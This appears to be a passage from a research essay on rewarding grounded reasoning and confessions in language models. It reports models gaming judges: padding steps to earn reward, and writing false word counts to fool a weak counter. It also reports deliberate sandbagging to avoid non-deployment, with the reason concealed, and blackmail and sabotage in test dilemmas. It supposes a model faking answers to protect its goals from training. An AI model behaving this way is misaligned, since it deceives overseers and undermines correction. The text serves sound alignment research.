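A citation can mislead about where an answer came from. Suppose a user asks who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. A model could read a retrieved page and answer from it. It could also answer "Wilhelm Röntgen" from memory, then find and cite a page that agrees. The finished text is the same either way, so an entailment judge must give it the same score. A citation reward like Ground-GRPO's reinforces both methods, because it checks only whether the cited document supports the statement.

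The practice is harmless in the Röntgen example but becomes risky when the model's memory is wrong or experts disagree, because a search for pages that support a claim will often find one. The reader then assumes the model based its answer on that page, when the model chose the answer before reading anything.

A historian who remembers a date and then looks up a source for it isn't being dishonest, provided she would change the date if the source disagreed. A researcher can test a model the same way, by replacing the name on the retrieved page and checking whether the answer changes or the model at least mentions the disagreement. If the model ignores the change and cites another page, its answer didn't depend on the page it first cited.

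### Rewarding supported steps

Another approach is to reward the reasoning that comes before the answer. Three groups have done this with entailment judges or something similar.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, present evidence that rewarding only correct final answers can make models less truthful. On one hallucination benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 picked the factually correct answer for 70.6% of questions, while DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart with large-scale reasoning training, did so for only 51.8%. In 200 cases where only R1 failed, most of the errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. Their method, FSPO, therefore scores each sentence of the reasoning.

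*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng et al., 2026) applies a similar reward, FaithRL, to small models that answer questions from a supplied text. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) develops VERITAS for models that search several times before answering.

| Method | Judge | Reward for reasoning | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSPO | HHEM-2.1, a hallucination detector from the company Vectara | +1 for an entailed sentence, 0 for a neutral one, −1 for a contradicted one | Truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
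| FaithRL | HHEM-2.1 | +1 for a supported sentence, −1 for any other, if the final answer is correct | Supported answers rose from 66.2% to 81.0% (a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) |
| VERITAS | A 14-billion-parameter model trained on verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A small bonus when reasoning makes proper use of the search results | Reasoning that did so rose from 60.8% to 69.7% (Qwen2.5-7B) |

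FSPO adds the average sentence score to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. It also adjusts GRPO so that sentences in the same response can get different advantages. If a response has an advantage of +1, the words in any contradicted sentence get −1. If a response has an advantage of −1, its entailed sentences get +1, even though they led to a worse result. Phrases such as "Wait" count as neutral and keep the response's advantage.

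The rise on TruthfulQA overstates the effect of the sentence scores, because the baseline model had no reinforcement learning. Training also included 8,000 maths problems, which helps explain why accuracy on school maths rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. Plain GRPO trained on the same data is a fairer comparison, and FSPO also outperformed it on the two benchmarks that Li and Ng tracked during training.

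FaithRL penalizes every sentence of the reasoning if the final answer is wrong. When the judge finds an unsupported sentence, FaithRL also samples a new continuation from just before that sentence. The two versions share the same opening, so any difference in reward applies only to the text after it.

The policy soon learned to exploit the sentence reward by writing steps that were correct but added nothing, the kind of padding the summarization record would suggest. Nie and colleagues responded with penalties for too many sentences and for overly long ones. Answer accuracy (F1) fell from 56.8 to 44.7 without the penalty on sentence count, and to 32.7 without the penalty on sentence length. Without either penalty, outputs grew so long that training collapsed.

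With those limits in place, the improvement also appeared when measured by Qwen3-32B, a judge that was not used for the reward. On questions about news articles, the share of sentences it marked as unsupported in the reasoning behind correct answers fell from 21.0% to 6.1%.

In VERITAS, a correct answer earns 1, while the bonus for using the search results has a weight of only 0.05. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The judge agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples, though the human was one of the paper's authors. Xu and colleagues assessed earlier search models with a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but measured the gain from their own training with the model that had supplied the reward, so the rise to 69.7% may include some overfitting to that judge.

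The researchers added the bonus only after the first pass through the training data. When they used it from the start, the judge's score rose further, to 76.6%, but accuracy was 43.3%. They describe this result as reward hacking, but it could also be an ordinary trade-off between two goals, since accuracy was no worse than without any bonus.

### Did the model use the step?

A supported step shows that the model wrote something the evidence supports, but not that the step contributed to the answer. Xu and colleagues' own measurements give reason to doubt that it did. They compared two versions of an earlier search model, one with an extra reward for correct formatting. Both answered about 43% of questions correctly, but the answer appeared in the reasoning just before it 81% of the time in the ordinary version and only 15% of the time in the version with the formatting reward. In one trace,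 the model wrote "I need to find out who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics" and went straight to "Wilhelm Röntgen". It may have taken the name from the search results or from memory, but it didn't need to write out the step.

Nie and colleagues tested influence more directly by deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time and measuring how much less probable the answer became. They started from the sentence with the largest effect, used the same method to find the earlier sentence that most influenced it, and repeated this until they reached the source text. These sentences formed a key path through the reasoning.

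Before training, 67.4% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to the news questions were supported, but only 39.1% of its key paths were free of unsupported sentences. If both figures cover the same questions, at least 28% of the answers were supported but had an unsupported sentence on their key path. Training on correct answers alone improved the answers but made the key paths worse, while FaithRL improved both.

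Deleting a sentence does test its influence, but the test is limited. A sentence that merely states the answer early will make the same words more probable later, regardless of what led the model to that answer. The method also follows only one sentence at each stage.

Another experiment suggests that many unsupported steps were sincere mistakes. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 turn such steps into new questions about the same articles. The untrained model gave unsupported answers to 59% of them, so it had often misread the article and not just written a stray sentence. The 59% is inflated because, for each case, they kept whichever of five questions caused the most errors. After FaithRL training, the rate fell to 31%.

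Rewarding steps can therefore correct misreadings, but it gives less protection against a model that reaches its answer one way and explains it another. The same doubt remains about EvidenceRL's legal explanations.

### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a reward for candour. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a prompt, a system message asked it to report on its answer. The report had to list the explicit and implicit instructions that applied, state whether the answer followed each one, and name any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scored the report for completeness and accuracy. This score did not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admitted to cheating kept any reward it had gained by cheating.

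In one task, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an 11-word opening sentence. In its confession, it reported that it had tried to meet the word counts and failed.

OpenAI used this kind of task to train a model against a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge with false word counts in its answers, so the judge detected fewer and fewer violations. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly every violation.

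*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this result by the effort each option takes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. In the confession, denying the cheating might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission can point to the exact line of code, which a judge can easily check. As long as the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward.

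The argument is weaker for subtle misconduct. If a judge would notice a hidden flaw only 1% of the time but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it 10% of the time, leaving the flaw out earns more reward. The model could still look thorough by filling its report with minor faults. Confession training should therefore work best on obvious cheating and worst on the subtle misconduct that developers most need help finding.

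Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those with no misbehaviour. It would therefore have left about 9% of its misbehaviour unconfessed if it misbehaved in half the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, for example when the model failed to recognize that it had made a mistake.

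A follow-up found that an improved version of the training mainly changed confessions when the model had misbehaved. The model became more likely to say it had violated an instruction, where before it had often said it was unsure. One exception was a test in which the model learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, and deliberately gave wrong answers. In many of its confessions, it admitted the wrong answers but didn't explicitly give the reason. Barak and colleagues consider these borderline cases. But the missing reason is the important part for judging honesty, because it makes the wrong answers deceptive.

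Checking a confession is like checking groundedness, except that the source is the model's own conduct. The judge can compare "I did not meet the word count" with the letter, but it has no record of what the model believed or intended unless that appears in the model's written reasoning. Still, confession training rewards the model for volunteering such information, and an entailment reward does not. A confession could state that a summary was slanted, or that the model doubted a claim it had copied from a factsheet. OpenAI doesn't report testing either kind of confession.

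### What carries over from training

A reward can shape a model's behaviour without giving it the motive the developer intended. Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but thinks the grader expects another. It might give the expected answer simply to earn the reward, or because it reasons that a low score would cause training to change its goals.

If the expected answer earned the reward, training would reinforce a statement the model didn't believe. A judge that compared the answer with a reference couldn't detect this.

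Whether training in honest behaviour carries over to new situations seems to depend on the training method. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for that behaviour, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

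A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, did better still. It reduced misbehaviour about as much as a set of dilemmas 28 times as large, although the model itself faced no dilemma in these conversations. The model trained on advice also misbehaved least in a separate, broader assessment. Training on close copies of the test had improved test results without a matching improvement elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues regard this as a risk because it makes remaining problems harder to detect.

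Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such close copies. Its blackmail rate in the test was near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The other methods have succeeded mostly on one family of failures in older models.

None of these experiments used entailment rewards, but a reward for supported sentences resembles the training that worked least well for Kutasov and colleagues, because both reinforce good behaviour on one kind of prompt without giving reasons for it. By analogy, a model trained with an entailment reward might learn to stick to its sources when answering factual questions and still write a false press statement for a client. Running MASK on a model before and after this training would test that directly, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

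### Lies that groundedness makes harder

Supporters of entailment rewards can reply that groundedness is useful even when it falls short of honesty. A doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's record needs to know what the record contains, whatever the model believes. A reader can check a claim against a cited passage in a minute, while checking a claim from a model's memory may take an hour of research.

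Requiring groundedness also rules out some lies. If the prompt in the MASK example had included the official poverty figures, an entailment judge would have flagged the false press statement without knowing anything about the model's beliefs. A model that may write only supported sentences can mislead only through selection, order or tone, and each of these still leaves the reader some usable information. Anyone who read the *JANUS* summaries to the end would still have found nearly all the unfavourable facts.

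How well an entailment check protects against dishonesty depends on who chooses the source. If a user supplies the official statistics, the model has to base its answer on them. But a model that runs its own search can look for a page that agrees with the claim it was already going to make, and the judge will find the claim supported.
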